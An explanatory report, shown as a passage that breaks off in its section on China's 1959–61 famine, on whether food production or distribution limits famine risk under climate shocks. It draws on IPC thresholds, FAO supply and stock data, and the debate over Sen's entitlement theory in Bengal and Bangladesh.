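# Whether food production or food distribution is the binding constraint on famine risk under climate shocks

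## What famine is and what a binding constraint is

Famine is an acute food crisis that causes many excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond those expected without the crisis. Disease usually kills more victims than starvation does, as Atkins noted in *Famine* (2009), because starving people are less able to resist infection. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) links most documented famines to harvest failures, often after drought or flood.

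A failed harvest can starve people in two ways. There may be too little food for everyone, or there may be enough but some people cannot get it because they have lost their wages, the price has doubled, or soldiers are blocking the road. Hardier crops and bigger grain stores help with the first problem, while cash, trucks, open ports and truces help with the second. Anyone planning for climate shocks, from an ordinary drought to the years of cooling that might follow a nuclear war, needs to know which problem determines how many people die. This is hard to tell, partly because a drought worsens both at once.

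### How analysts identify a famine

The common yardstick is the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification, or IPC, which analysts in Somalia developed in 2004 and which UN agencies, governments and aid groups now run together. It grades hunger in five phases, from minimal (Phase 1) through stressed, crisis and emergency to Phase 5. IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021) sets three thresholds for famine, and an area has to reach all of them:

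- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of children under five are acutely malnourished, which in practice means far too thin for their height;
- at least two people in every 10,000 die each day, or four in every 10,000 children under five, from starvation or from malnutrition and disease together.

Analysts leave out deaths from violence, and the area or group must contain at least 10,000 people. A rate of two deaths per 10,000 people a day would kill about 7% of a population in a year, and it is four times the highest rate that the IPC scale allows for Phases 1 and 2.

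Phase 5 is called "famine" when it describes an area and "catastrophe" when it describes a household. Households can be in catastrophe while their district is not in famine, either because they make up less than a fifth of its households or because malnutrition and deaths have not yet reached the famine thresholds. Where war keeps survey teams out, analysts can still conclude that there is "famine with reasonable evidence", which IPC (2024) describes as clear evidence that the area has passed two of the thresholds and a reasoned judgement that it has probably passed the third.

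*Rethinking current famine classification*, a letter to *The Lancet* by de Zwarte, de Waal and Lumey, criticises the death threshold as suited to rural Africa. In rural Somalia or South Sudan, deaths would have to rise six- or seven-fold to reach two per 10,000 people a day. In Gaza, where fewer than 0.1 people per 10,000 died each day before October 2023, they would have to rise more than 20-fold. Deaths also rise only after food has been short for some time. In the western Netherlands in 1944, rations fell below 1,500 kcal a day three months before mortality rose. If these criticisms are right, a record of famines based on the fixed threshold will over-represent poor rural places, where bad harvests also do the most harm.

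Chronic undernourishment differs from famine. A chronically undernourished person eats too little for an active and healthy life, year after year, mostly because of poverty, while a famine, by Atkins's account, lasts some months or perhaps a year or two. A country can have widespread chronic undernourishment without famine. Most acute hunger also falls short of famine. PreventionWeb's *2026 Global report on food crises* (2026) reports that 266 million people were acutely food-insecure in 2025, 22.9% of the population that analysts covered, yet the IPC confirmed famine that year only in parts of Gaza and Sudan. Chronic hunger still raises famine risk, because people who already eat too little have no margin when a shock comes.

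### Supply, access and distribution

Whether "enough food" exists is a matter of bookkeeping. Over any period, the food that comes into a country's system has to equal the food that goes out of it:

harvest + imports − exports + stock drawdown = food + feed + fuel + seed + losses

or, with a letter for each term in the same order,

H + M − X + D = F + A + B + S + L.

D is the amount owners take out of storage, and it is negative when they add to stocks. The left side is aggregate supply. On the right side, only F is food for people. Animals eat A, refineries turn B into biofuel, farmers plant S, and L is lost to rats, mould and spillage.

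Suppose a country harvests 100 units of grain, imports 10, exports 20 and leaves its stocks alone. Of the 90 units left to use, people eat 50, livestock eat 25, refineries take 5, farmers sow 4 and 6 go to waste. A drought then cuts the harvest by 15. If the country exports 5 units less, imports 4 more and feeds its animals 6 less, people still eat 50. So a fall in H need not cause a fall in F, and much of what happens after a drought is a contest over which other term changes. Some people still lose out, because meat becomes more expensive and foreign customers don't get the grain they expected to buy.

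The identity also doesn't show how food is divided, because F is a total. It stays the same whether everyone eats an equal share or half the country eats double and the other half eats nothing. Two more terms cover this division. Access is a household's ability to obtain food by growing it, buying it, earning it or receiving it as a gift. The economist Amartya Sen built a theory of famine on a similar idea, which he called entitlement. Distribution is everything between harvest and meal that decides who eats, including storage, transport, trade, incomes, prices, relief and deliberate denial of food.

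The IPC manual defines "availability" slightly differently, including markets and transport as well as harvests, reserves and imports. A washed-out bridge therefore counts as an availability problem even when there is plenty of grain behind it. This report's question is whether production or distribution is the constraint, and here the bridge belongs under distribution, because growing more grain behind it would not feed the people cut off.

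### What it means for a limit to bind

The term "binding constraint" comes from optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best outcome within limits. A constraint binds if relaxing it slightly improves the outcome. Suppose a port has 1,000 tonnes of relief grain and trucks that can carry 300 tonnes a week. Adding a truck would get more food inland each week, but adding grain to the port would not, so truck capacity is the binding constraint even though the grain is also essential. Economists call the gain from relaxing a constraint by one unit its shadow price, which is zero if the constraint has slack. In a famine, the binding constraint is the one that would reduce deaths if relaxed slightly, when relaxing the others by a similar amount would reduce them much less or not at all.

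The binding constraint need not be what started the crisis. In Tufts University's *Predicting the Conditions That Create Famine* (2026), Paul Howe, director of the university's Feinstein International Center, makes a related distinction. Drought, war or an economic shock puts people under pressure, but Howe argues that famine also requires a "hold", something that stops the pressure from easing. One model of the 1998 famine in southern Sudan counts counterinsurgency warfare and drought as pressures and a ban on humanitarian flights as one of the holds. Flights could have helped within days, while better rain would have helped the following year.

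A hypothetical group of 100 people illustrates the limits set by food production and distribution. Each person needs 2,100 kcal a day, the average intake that the IPC scale treats as minimally adequate. The group's supply averages 2,900 kcal per person, but 90 people get 3,100 each and the other ten get 1,100 each.

If farmers produce 5% more and everyone's food grows in proportion, the ten go from 1,100 to 1,155 kcal each and are still starving. The extra 14,500 kcal is more than their combined shortfall of 10,000, but nearly all of it goes to people who already have enough. With the shares fixed, output would have to rise by 91% for the ten to reach 2,100 each. If the ninety instead give the ten 10,000 kcal, about 3.4% of the original total, the hunger ends and each of the ninety still eats nearly 3,000. Distribution is the binding constraint in this example, because each kilocalorie moved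 closes about 26 times as much of the gap as each extra kilocalorie grown.

A crop failure changes the sums. The table lets supply fall and cuts everyone's food by the same percentage.

| Loss of supply | Average (kcal) | Each of the ninety | Each of the ten | Share of remaining food to move to end the hunger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 3,100 | 1,100 | 3.4% |
| 10% | 2,610 | 2,790 | 990 | 4.3% |
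| 20% | 2,320 | 2,480 | 880 | 5.3% |
| 27.6% | 2,100 | 2,245 | 797 | 6.2% |
| 35% | 1,885 | 2,015 | 715 | No amount is enough |

Better sharing can still feed everyone up to a loss of about 28%, though as the loss grows, more food has to move and the people giving it up have less to spare. Past that point, average food per person falls below need, so no amount of sharing is enough and supply is the binding constraint.

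Sharing still matters there, however. At a loss of 35%, equal shares would give all 100 people 1,885 kcal, a tenth less than they need, which most adults could probably survive for a good while. If shares stayed unchanged, ten people would get only 715 kcal and would die. The risk of death climbs steeply as intake falls, so the same total shortage kills far fewer people when it is spread across everyone.

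### How prices join the two limits

The example assumes that gains and losses of food follow the existing shares, but markets often work differently. Suppose the ninety can afford to go on eating 3,100 kcal whatever grain costs. Then a loss of only 3% of the total food supply falls entirely on the ten. The price rises until they can afford only 230 kcal each, down from 1,100. There is still far more food than the 100 people need.

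The 5% rise did almost nothing under fixed shares, but it would end the hunger if the ninety were full and would not eat more, because the extra output would push the price down and go to the ten. In such a market both limits bind, and either a little more grain or a little more money for the poor would be enough. Real places fall somewhere between the two cases, so disagreements about whether extra production prevents famine are often about who would get the extra food.

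Production and access are even more closely linked for farming households, because the harvest is both their food and their income. In the IPC manual's example of a drought, poor rain cuts the harvest, so families have to buy more of their food when prices are high and there is little paid work. The drop in production therefore reduces their access to food before anyone has measured the national supply.

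### Scale, time and the size of the shock

Whether a famine is labelled a supply failure or a distribution failure also depends on the area being considered. For the world as a whole, imports and exports cancel, and supply is the harvest plus whatever comes out of storage. For a single country, imports count as supply. A grain ship that never sails to a hungry country is therefore a distribution failure at the global level and a supply failure at the national level. The same applies to regions within a country. Similar climatic conditions set off famines in northern China in the 1870s and the 1920s. Our World in Data estimates that the first killed 9 to 13 million people and the second half a million, with much better transport as one important reason for the difference. Local crops failed both times, but in the 1920s relief could reach the region.

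National averages can hide a famine as easily as world averages can. The November 2026 update in IPC's *Somalia* (2026) covered the receding risk of famine among displaced people around one town, Baidoa. An analyst could learn little about them from Somalia's total grain supply. Food per head also hides differences within a household, where parents may go short of food so that their children can eat, or the reverse.

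The binding constraint also depends on the timescale. Within a week, the only food available is what is already in shops, warehouses or neighbours' houses. Over a season, ships can bring food and governments can open their reserves. Over a year or more, people can change the harvest by planting more land or different crops, but a low harvest also does more harm than it did at first, because a country can draw down a stock only once. A reserve equal to 30% of a year's use covers a 10% loss for three years, or a 30% loss for one. A shock that looks like a problem of transport and money in its first year may therefore be a food shortage by its third.

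As the table shows, sharing can work when losses are small but not when they are large. The 28% figure is for a hypothetical population of 100 people, and the real-world figure depends on food stocks, animal feed and government export policies.

Asking whether production or distribution is the single constraint on famine leaves all of this out. It is more useful to ask for which shocks, where and when each one binds.

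## How much food the world produces per person

The world grows considerably more food than its people need, and output per person is well above its 1960s level. Most of the evidence comes from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), whose national figures go back to 1961. Its main measures of output per person give rather different rates of growth.

The broadest measure is total farm output, which FAO calculates by adding up crops and livestock at fixed prices. FAO's *L’augmentation de la production alimentaire, l’allongement des chaînes d’approvisionnement* (2026), a summary of its latest yearly report on food and agriculture, reports that output grew 62% between 2000 and 2024, on 2% less land. World population grew by about a third in those years, so output per person rose by a little over a fifth. At fixed prices, a tonne of beef counts many times more than a tonne of wheat,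 so a shift towards meat raises this measure faster than it raises calories.

According to FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025), total cereal production rose 27% over those years, to 3.1 billion tonnes. Production per person grew more slowly, from 350 kg in 2010 to about 380 kg in 2024. In 1961 it was roughly 285 kg.

FAO also estimates the calories available per person per day, which it calls dietary energy supply. For each country, its statisticians draw up a food balance sheet that matches total supply with total use, then convert the amount used as food into kilocalories and divide by population. The world figure was 2,358 kcal in the mid-1960s and 2,803 in the late 1990s, according to the encyclopedia entry *Dietary energy supply*. FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023* gives 2,825 for 2010 and 3,016 for 2023, the latest year and the first above 3,000. FAO changed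 its method between 2009 and 2010, so the older and newer figures aren't exactly comparable. Of the nearly 200 kcal gained per person after 2010, cereals supplied only 10, while vegetable oils and livestock products supplied more than 60 each.

Growth in farm productivity has slowed to under 0.5% a year, the lowest rate in 60 years, and FAO names climate change, new pests and cuts in public research funding as likely causes. Population is growing by more than 0.8% a year, so at these rates farmers would need more land, fertiliser or other inputs just to keep output per person level. However, OECD's *Agricultural and food markets trends and prospects* projects that productivity gains will keep pace with demand until 2035. Its baseline uses set assumptions about the weather, so it is little guide to the effects of a run of failed harvests.

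### Asia and sub-Saharan Africa

The food supply in sub-Saharan Africa was 2,058 kcal per person per day in the mid-1960s and 2,057 in the mid-1980s, while the world average rose by almost 300. By the late 1990s the region's supply had reached only 2,195. African harvests grew over those decades, but population grew faster, so food output per person fell. Rising imports helped keep the calorie supply from falling too. The average for the whole continent, including the better-supplied north, has stayed between 2,545 and 2,583 kcal since 2010. Asia's average rose from 2,694 kcal in 2010 to 2,991 in 2023, which FAO attributes to economic growth, better farming and trade.

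Even the African figure overstates what African farmers grow, because the continent accounts for a larger share of world cereal imports than of world cereal exports. African diets also leave less room to switch to cheaper food when grain becomes expensive. Cereals and starchy roots such as cassava supply 62% of Africa's calories, and animal products supply less than 8%. A household in Europe can eat less meat and more bread, but a family that lives on maize porridge already eats about the cheapest calories on sale.

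### The 2026 harvest in calories

In December 2026, FAO forecast a cereal harvest of 3,000 million tonnes for the year, 1.7% below the 2025 record. That is 361 kg for each of about 8.3 billion people, or just under a kilogram a day.

By standard food-composition tables, a kilogram of wheat contains about 3,340 kcal, maize 3,560 and milled rice 3,600. The world's mix of grains averages about 3,450 kcal per kilogram, so each person's share provides roughly 3,400 kcal a day. The choice of conversion factor matters little, since treating the whole harvest as wheat gives 3,300 kcal and treating it all as rice gives about 3,560. A person needs 2,100 kcal a day by the IPC's standard and 2,330 by FAO's reference for a healthy diet. Cereals alone contain 45% to 60% more energy than people need, before counting potatoes, cassava, pulses, sugar, oil crops, fruit or fish.

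Mixing data series is an easy way to get this sum wrong. FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026), the monthly source of the 3,000 million tonnes figure, counts rice after milling. The annual production series counts it as paddy, with the husk still on, and paddy weighs about 50% more than milled rice. This is the main reason the 2024 harvest is 3,100 million tonnes in the annual series and only about 2,870 million in the monthly one.

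### Where the crops go

People eat much less grain than they grow. FAO estimates that in 2023, 45% of the world's cereals went directly to food, 35% to animal feed, and 20% to seed, losses and industrial uses such as ethanol. At those shares, the 2026 harvest would provide about 1,530 kcal per person per day as food, 1,190 as feed and 680 for everything else. FAO counts only about 1,280 kcal of cereals in the average diet. Most of the roughly 250 kcal difference is probably bran, which millers remove when they make white flour and often sell as feed.

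Livestock return some of what they eat as food, supplying about 500 kcal per person per day and 36% of the world's protein, though part of that comes from grass and from the meal left after pressing oilseeds. A larger share of vegetable oil than of cereals goes to non-food uses. Biodiesel and other non-food products use 45% of the oil, slightly more than the 42% that goes directly to food.

The 3,016 kcal includes food that shops and households throw away, because FAO's loss estimate covers only the stages before retail. If shops and households waste a fifth of it, average intake is about 2,400 kcal, which is much closer to need.

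Regions use their grain very differently. The last column of the table shows how far each region's food supply could fall before its average reached 2,100 kcal, assuming no waste and equal sharing.

| Region | Food supply, 2023 (kcal per person per day) | Cereals used as food | Cereals used as feed | Fall that would bring the average to 2,100 kcal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 2,556 | 69% | 17% | 18% |
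| Asia | 2,991 | 56% | 30% | 30% |
| Oceania | 3,137 | 25% | 58% | 33% |
| Americas | 3,438 | 21% | 43% | 39% |
| Europe | 3,490 | 24% | 55% | 40% |
| World | 3,016 | 45% | 35% | 30% |

Africa has the smallest margin, with the least food per person and the least animal-feed grain that people could eat instead. A realistic allowance for waste would make all the figures in the last column much lower.

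Animals eat roughly 1,040 million tonnes of cereals a year worldwide. A tenth of that would meet the energy needs of about 470 million people for a year. Some of it could go to people at once, since feed stores hold much the same maize and wheat that people eat. How quickly the rest becomes available depends on the animals. Farmers slaughter broiler chickens at about six weeks, pigs at about six months and beef cattle at well over a year, so if they stop replacing animals, poultry feed becomes available within weeks and cattle feed much later. Slaughtering early is quicker and adds some meat to the food supply, but only once. Ethanol plants can shut within days, but several countries require fuel suppliers to blend ethanol into petrol, and governments would have to suspend those laws.

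Most of this grain is far from where people are hungry, so it would also have to be shipped, which takes weeks. Tens of millions of tonnes could probably be diverted from feed and fuel to food within a few months, and considerably more by the following season. For that to happen, either the price of the grain has to rise, which hurts the poor first, or governments have to order the change or pay for it. In an extreme crop loss, governments would have to go much further.

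### Grain in store

FAO's December forecasts put world cereal stocks at a record 979.9 million tonnes by the end of the current season, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ (*ФАО вновь повысила прогноз запасов зерновых на конец сезона*, 2026). That is about 33% of the 2,974 million tonnes the world uses in a year, or 120 days' use. In November FAO gave a slightly lower stocks-to-use ratio of 32.4%, apparently because it divides by the following season's use, which is usually larger. In early 2026, FAO's forecasts for the previous season already had the ratio heading for its highest level since 2001.

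If people ate all this grain and fed none to animals, it would meet everyone's energy needs for about six months. This overstates how long the stocks would last, because mills and ports need some grain on hand to keep running. Countries' seasons also end in different months, so the full 980 million tonnes is never in store at once.

The location of grain stocks matters as much as their size. Most estimates put about half of world cereal stocks in China, but outside analysts have to infer this because the Chinese government does not publish the size of its reserves. China uses a little over a fifth of the world's cereals. If it holds half the stocks, the rest of the world has about 490 million tonnes, or about 21% of the 2,300 million tonnes it uses. China's reserves help other countries mainly by keeping China from buying abroad in a bad year. India also holds large stocks, and AgroSpectrum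 India reported that both countries were adding to their wheat and rice stocks in 2025/26.

Most of the grain that importers can count on is in the exporting countries, which hold much smaller stocks relative to demand than the world as a whole. In late 2025 FAO forecast that the major exporters would end the season with stocks of coarse grain (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) equal to 12.9% of a year's domestic use and exports, or about 47 days' worth. The world ratio for the same grains was 23.6%.

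Rising cereal stocks don't always mean that the world is safer. FAO attributes most of this season's increase to wheat accumulating in Russia and Ukraine, where disruption is holding back exports. The December forecast is for world cereal trade to fall by about 4% while stocks reach a record. Some of the grain in those stocks would have been sold to importers if it could have been shipped.

### Why hunger does not follow supply

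About 645 million people, or 7.8% of the world's population, were undernourished in 2025, according to WHO's *UN report* (2026), which summarises the annual hunger estimates of five UN agencies. The range given at a UN briefing on the report was 608 to 696 million. The share has fallen every year since 2022, when it was 8.6%. Africa now has more hungry people than Asia, 309 million compared with 292 million, and 20% of Africa's population is hungry.

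Even so, 61 million more people were hungry in 2025 than in 2019, according to *UN Hunger Report 2026* (2026), a response by IPES-Food, an international panel of food-system experts. Population growth accounts for part of the increase, but the share of people who were hungry also rose slightly, from about 7.5% in 2019, although the 2025 cereal harvest was the largest on record.

Hungry people lack little grain compared with what the world grows. If each of the 645 million were short of 300 kcal a day, together they would need about 20 million more tonnes of cereals a year. That is 0.7% of the harvest and about as much as the world will add to its stocks this season. If the average shortfall were twice as large, they would need 1.4%.

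Most of the extra grain from the 2025 harvest did not go to people who were short of food. The harvest was 6.1% larger than the one before, according to figures in MercoPress' *FAO expects world cereal output and trade projected to decline* (2026), a gain of about 175 million tonnes. Use rose by 2.7% and stocks by 9.5%, or roughly 80 million tonnes each. For coarse grains, FAO had forecast that use would rise by 32 million tonnes, with 18 million going to feed and only 4 million to food. The number of hungry people fell by 14 million in 2025, but much of that harvest reached consumers only in 2026, so some of its effect may not show yet.

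The hunger estimates also depend on the supply estimates. As Our World in Data's *Daily per capita caloric supply* (2026) explains, calorie supply is an input to the undernourishment figures. FAO does not count hungry people one by one. It takes the average calories available, subtracts retail waste, assumes a spread of intakes around that average and works out how many people fall below a minimum requirement. With the simplest bell-shaped curve on a logarithmic scale, the share below the minimum is

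P = Φ[(ln m − ln M + σ²/2) / σ], where σ² = ln(1 + c²).

Here M is average intake, m is the minimum requirement, c is the standard deviation of intake divided by M, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. FAO's own curve is somewhat more flexible. The minimum is below 2,100 kcal because it is the requirement for light activity at the lowest healthy body weight.

With an average of 2,900 kcal, a minimum of 1,850 and a spread c of 0.30, the formula gives 8.3% undernourished, close to the actual world figure. If everyone's food rises by 5%, the share falls to 6.0%, and if it drops by 10%, the share nearly doubles to 15%. Narrowing the spread to 0.25 without changing the average lowers the share from 8.3% to 4.4%. Supply matters a good deal in this model because many people eat close to the minimum. However, the model assumes that gains and losses spread in proportion to what people already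 eat, and the 2025 harvest suggests that gains don't.

### What the averages hide and how good the data are

A regional average of calories doesn't show who goes short, and it measures only energy. In 2025 about 2.1 billion people, 25.8% of the world, at times had to eat less or worse food than they needed. That is more than three times the number of undernourished people. In Africa the share was 56.6%. An annual average also doesn't show what happens in the months before harvest, when farming families have often run out of their own grain and prices are highest.

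FAO's food balance sheets cover 178 countries and combine reported data with modelling. Where a government reports no figure for food, feed or losses, FAO estimates it. Its food model starts from last year's consumption and adjusts for changes in income and population. If a country's supply and use still don't match, FAO spreads the difference over the items that have no official figure and records whatever it cannot place as a residual. *Traceable and Scalable Food Balance Sheets* (Zhao, Chepeliev and colleagues, 2025) criticises the sheets' limited transparency. Because the food model carries last year's diet forward, it could easily miss a sudden fall in what people eat, which matters most in a famine.

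A 10% overestimate would matter much more for Africa than for the world as a whole. The true world average would still be about 2,700 kcal, but Africa's would be about 2,300 kcal, slightly below FAO's reference for a healthy diet even before subtracting what shops and households waste.

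## Whether famines need a food shortage: Sen's argument and its critics

A country's food supply per person can hold steady while some of its people lose the means to buy food. In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen argued that several twentieth-century famines began this way, and that officials and economists were wrong to look for a fall in food supply per person (a "food availability decline") behind every famine. Few economists dispute his logic, but they do dispute the history, especially that of the 1943 Bengal famine, which Sen and a few persistent critics have argued over since the 1980s.

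### How a person loses command over food

In Sen's terms, a person's endowment is what they own that can get them food, such as land, animals, savings or the ability to work. Their entitlement is the set of all combinations of food and other goods they could lawfully obtain with that endowment or claim from the state. In Sen's account, people have to starve when none of those combinations includes enough food.

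For someone who buys and sells at market prices, the condition for starving is

p · x < m

where x lists everything the person owns, including the labour they can sell, p lists the prices, and m is the cost of the cheapest adequate diet. People can cross this line because they lose part of x, as when a herder's cattle die, or because prices move against them. The total amount of food in the country does not appear in the condition. A shortage can push people over the line by raising m, but so can anything else that makes food dearer or labour cheaper.

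Suppose a labourer earns 100 a day and spends 70 of it on the 2,000 kcal they need. If the price of food doubles, the same diet costs 140, and the whole wage buys only about 1,430 kcal, with nothing left for rent or fuel. By spending the whole wage on food, the labourer could have coped with a price rise of up to 43%, or with losing up to 30% of their work at the old price. Smaller shocks can also make the diet unaffordable when they combine. If the price of food rises by 20% and work falls by 20%, the diet costs 84 and the labourer earns 80.

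A sharecropper who takes home part of the rice crop loses food if the harvest fails, but a higher rice price does them little harm. Barbers and basket-makers are more exposed to price rises, because customers who spend all their money on rice stop buying haircuts and baskets. Sen's theory therefore predicts which occupations will suffer most, which a figure for total food supply cannot do.

### Bengal, 1943

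Bengal was then a province of British India with about 60 million people, who lived mostly on rice. Japan took Burma in early 1942 and cut off Bengal's rice imports from there. In October a cyclone hit the west of the province, and floods and a fungal disease followed. The winter harvest, which normally supplied nearly three-quarters of the year's rice, was 17% below the average of the previous four years. The price of rice in Calcutta rose from 13 to 14 rupees a maund (37 kg) in December 1942 to 37 rupees by the following August. The official Famine Inquiry Commission estimated about 1.5 million deaths, and Sen, using the Commission's method, estimated about three million.

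People ate the December 1942 crop during 1943, so Sen counted it towards 1943, along with that year's two smaller crops and net imports. The total was about 5% below the average of the previous five years but 13% above 1941, when there was no comparable famine. Sen also adjusted for wheat, population growth and imports that arrived too late to help, choosing assumptions that favoured the view that a food shortage caused the famine. Supply per person was still nearly 7% above 1941.

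The amount of rice a labourer's wage could buy changed far more than the rice supply did. According to farm and dairy records from the district of Birbhum, a male labourer's daily pay rose by 35% between December 1941 and May 1943 while the price of rice rose more than fivefold, so a day's work bought about a quarter as much rice as before. Sen attributes this to a war boom. The government printed money to pay for troops and construction, and people with war incomes outbid farm labourers for rice. Special supply schemes protected more than a million workers in Calcutta and their families, and from March 1943 officials bought rice in the countryside at market prices, which pushed those prices up further. Sen also blames farmers and traders who held back rice, hoping to sell it for more later.

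The victims were largely the people Sen's theory predicts. According to a survey of 386 villages, 9.6% of fishing families and 4.6% of farm-labouring families became destitute between January 1943 and May 1944, compared with 1.3% of peasants and sharecroppers. But this doesn't explain why the price of rice rose. A crop failure would also have raised it and hurt people who bought rice with wages.

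### The dispute over Bengal's harvest

The agricultural economist Peter Bowbrick (1986) argued in *The causes of famine* that Sen had misread the sources and that Bengal really was short of food. His simplest argument is that if there was plenty of rice and millions went without it, other people must have eaten an implausible amount. He accepts an estimate that the famine affected two-thirds of the population. If those people ate a fifth less than in 1941 while supply per person was 9% higher (Sen's figure before the adjustment for late imports), the other third would have had to eat about 67% more than in 1941.

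The result changes if fewer people went hungry. If a sixth of the population ate half as much as normal and supply was 5% below normal, everyone else would have eaten only 4% more than normal. The surveys suggest that 10 to 15 million people (a sixth to a quarter of the population) lost land or plough cattle or fell into a lower occupation, though many others went hungry without any of these happening to them. Bowbrick also points out that 1941 is a poor baseline, because the previous harvest was bad and there were local famines that year, which the government contained with relief.

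Bowbrick also questions Sen's war-boom explanation, because living costs in Calcutta rose slightly more slowly than in Madras or Bombay until the cyclone, and much faster afterwards. But the timing is less clear than this suggests, because the price of rice in Sen's Birbhum records rose 57% in the month to mid-October 1942, and the cyclone struck on 16 October.

Harvest statistics are the weakest part of the evidence on both sides. The historian Mark Tauger argues that the fungal disease brown spot destroyed much of Bengal's winter rice crop. In the *New York Review of Books*, Tauger and Sen (2011) argued over trials at two rice research stations hundreds of miles apart. None of the 15 winter varieties grown there resisted the disease, and yields often fell to a tenth of the previous year's. Tauger said the weather that autumn had helped the fungus spread across Bengal. Sen replied that two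 stations could not represent 27 districts.

Tauger's other objection, that the official harvest figures were forecasts, is harder to answer. Sen pointed out that the Commission had corrected them after the famine, but Tauger replied that it had corrected only the area planted, not the forecast yields. Disease reduces yields, so correcting the area would miss the losses it caused. Sen also cited a 1966 study by George Blyn, which found that Bengal's rice yields were higher in 1942–43 than in 1940–41, but Blyn relied on official crop statistics too.

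Nobody recorded how much old rice was left from earlier harvests, either. The Commission guessed there was enough for six weeks, but one of its members thought any real surplus had vanished years before. Six weeks' rice is more than 11% of a year's supply, so the guess is about as large as the shortfalls in dispute, which helps explain how analysts can reach opposite results. According to *Amartya Sen, the Bengal Famine and the Nobel Prize*, a polemic on Bowbrick's website, several economists have calculated from Sen's own data that supply in 1943 was probably 11% below 1941. It adds that a later re-examination by the economist Omkar Goswami also went against Sen.

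In *Drought and Famine in India, 1870–2016* (2019), Vimal Mishra and colleagues used weather records and a hydrological model to reconstruct soil moisture across India. Of the six major famines they examined, only the 1943 Bengal famine did not coincide with drought. Supporters of Sen often cite this result, but it only rules out drought, which neither Bowbrick nor Tauger blames for the famine. The case for crop disease rests partly on unusually wet weather in western Bengal in the autumn of 1942.

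In *Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency*, Cormac Ó Gráda (2008) takes a middle position, arguing that the shortfall was real but that Bengal could have coped with it in peacetime. If people had been hiding large amounts of rice, the government's searches should have found it. In June 1943 village committees and 30,000 temporary workers looked for hoards in the countryside, and in August officials visited 250,000 homes and businesses in and around Calcutta. They found a little over 300,000 tons in the districts, about 12 days of normal output, and almost none of it was surplus. This is strong evidence against Sen's claim about hoarding, but it doesn't refute the claim about wartime demand.

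The harvest alone, however, does not easily explain where people died. Crop losses were proportionately greatest in the west, but Ó Gráda puts about 65% of the excess deaths in the east, which normally had to bring in rice. The authorities had removed or destroyed boats there so that a Japanese invasion force could not use them. Black-market rice reached 40 rupees a maund in Calcutta and twice that in parts of the east. Across 24 districts, the fall in farm output explained almost none of the variation in deaths, although the sample is small and the output figures have the faults already described.

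The province also had little to spare, because a normal rice crop was barely enough for subsistence, as Ó Gráda wrote in History Ireland's *Demographic crisis*. In October 1943 the governor estimated the shortage at 655,000 tons and a leading rice trader put it at a million, or about 7% and 11% of a normal harvest. Britain's war cabinet had offered no more than 50,000 tons of wheat and 100,000 tons of barley that summer, and in September it decided it could not divert ships to carry more grain before the next harvest.

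Bowbrick argues that mistaking a shortage for a distribution problem is the deadlier error, because a government that makes it will not import food. He and Sen each say that the other's theory misled officials in 1943. Sen blames the officials' preoccupation with total supply, which looked adequate. Bowbrick replies, in the section "Boat denial policy", that the Bengal government did believe there was enough food and treated the famine as a distribution problem. Both charges are partly right. Officials thought that only a large shortage could cause a famine and that there was no large shortage, so they searched for hoards. Sen agrees that ending a famine takes a large public supply of food, whatever started it. More grain ships would have saved lives in Bengal on either account, so shipping was a binding constraint even if the harvest figures remain in doubt.

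### Bangladesh, 1974

The 1974 famine in Bangladesh is a stronger case for Sen because the harvest figures are less doubtful. Floods covered much of the country that summer, and the price of rice rose by 78% between July and October. At one point relief kitchens were feeding 4.35 million people, more than 6% of the population. The official death toll was 26,000, but the economist Mohiuddin Alamgir, whose surveys Sen used, estimated about a million deaths by January 1975 and another half a million over the following year.

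Yet rice output per person was higher in 1974 than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. The grain available per person after imports was also at its highest, at 15.9 ounces (about 450 g) a day. The table gives figures for the three districts that Alamgir's survey treated as famine districts, followed by the three where food per person fell most.

| District | Share of people fed at relief kitchens | Change in grain per person, 1973 to 1974 | Change in rice that a day's wage could buy, June to October 1974 |
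|---|---|---|---|
| Rangpur | 17.2% | +9.8% | −58% |
| Mymensingh | 11.9% | +10.7% | −70% |
| Sylhet | 7.6% | +3.3% | −58% |
| Barisal | 7.2% | −14.0% | −51% |
| Comilla | 3.5% | −7.5% | −34% |
| Patuakhali | 4.4% | −34.9% | −40% |

Relief grain accounts for part of the increase in the famine districts, but their harvests had also grown. Wages explain the pattern better than supply does, though the relationship is weaker than it looks from these six districts. Across all 19 districts, the rank correlation between the fall in rice wages and the severity of the famine was only 0.32.

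The floods hurt labourers by wiping out work in what would have been the busiest months for farm labour and by damaging the winter crop, which farmers would not harvest until about December. Sen acknowledges that counting that crop towards 1974 changes the year from a peak in food availability to a trough. But people began to die before that shortage arrived.

Traders had good reason to hold rice for the winter, but they seem to have held too much. In *The Performance of Rice Markets in Bangladesh during the 1974 Famine* (1985), the economist Martin Ravallion tested their behaviour against later prices and found that they had done so because they expected scarcity to raise prices more than it did. Press reports that exaggerated the flood damage helped to mislead them. Sen's price data fit this account, because rice became about a quarter cheaper between October and December, once the new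 crop came in. Mistaken beliefs about a future harvest can therefore raise the price of food that is already in the country.

The government had too little grain to calm the market. Its stocks during 1974 ranged from 130,000 to 347,000 tons, in a country that ate about a million tons a month. The United States threatened to cut off its food aid unless Bangladesh stopped selling jute to Cuba. Grain imports in September and October were less than a fifth of their level a year earlier. Sen accepts that the lack of stocks limited relief but denies that a fall in total supply caused the famine.

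*Famines and Economics* (Ravallion, 1996) reports that in Matlab, a rural area of Bangladesh where a research centre kept careful records of deaths, a 10% fall in the amount of rice a farm wage could buy was associated with about 6% more deaths during the 1974 famine. The link was about half as strong in other months. Ravallion's explanation is that the same loss of food does more harm to people who already eat very little, and Bangladesh's poor had been eating less and less for about a decade before 1974.

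### China, 1959–61

In China, grain production dropped by about 15% in 1959, and by 1960 it was more than a quarter below the 1958 level. Much of the decline came from the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign of forced industrialisation, which put farmers into communes and moved millions of them into steel-making and construction. Ravallion cites estimates of 15 to 30 million famine deaths.

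The state also took a larger share of the smaller harvest. Local officials had reported enormous crops, and in 1959 the government collected nearly 40% of the grain, compared with about a quarter two years earlier. City residents had a legal right to rations, and villagers had to live on what was left. China also kept exporting grain, about 4 million tons in 1959, enough to feed roughly 20 million people for a year.

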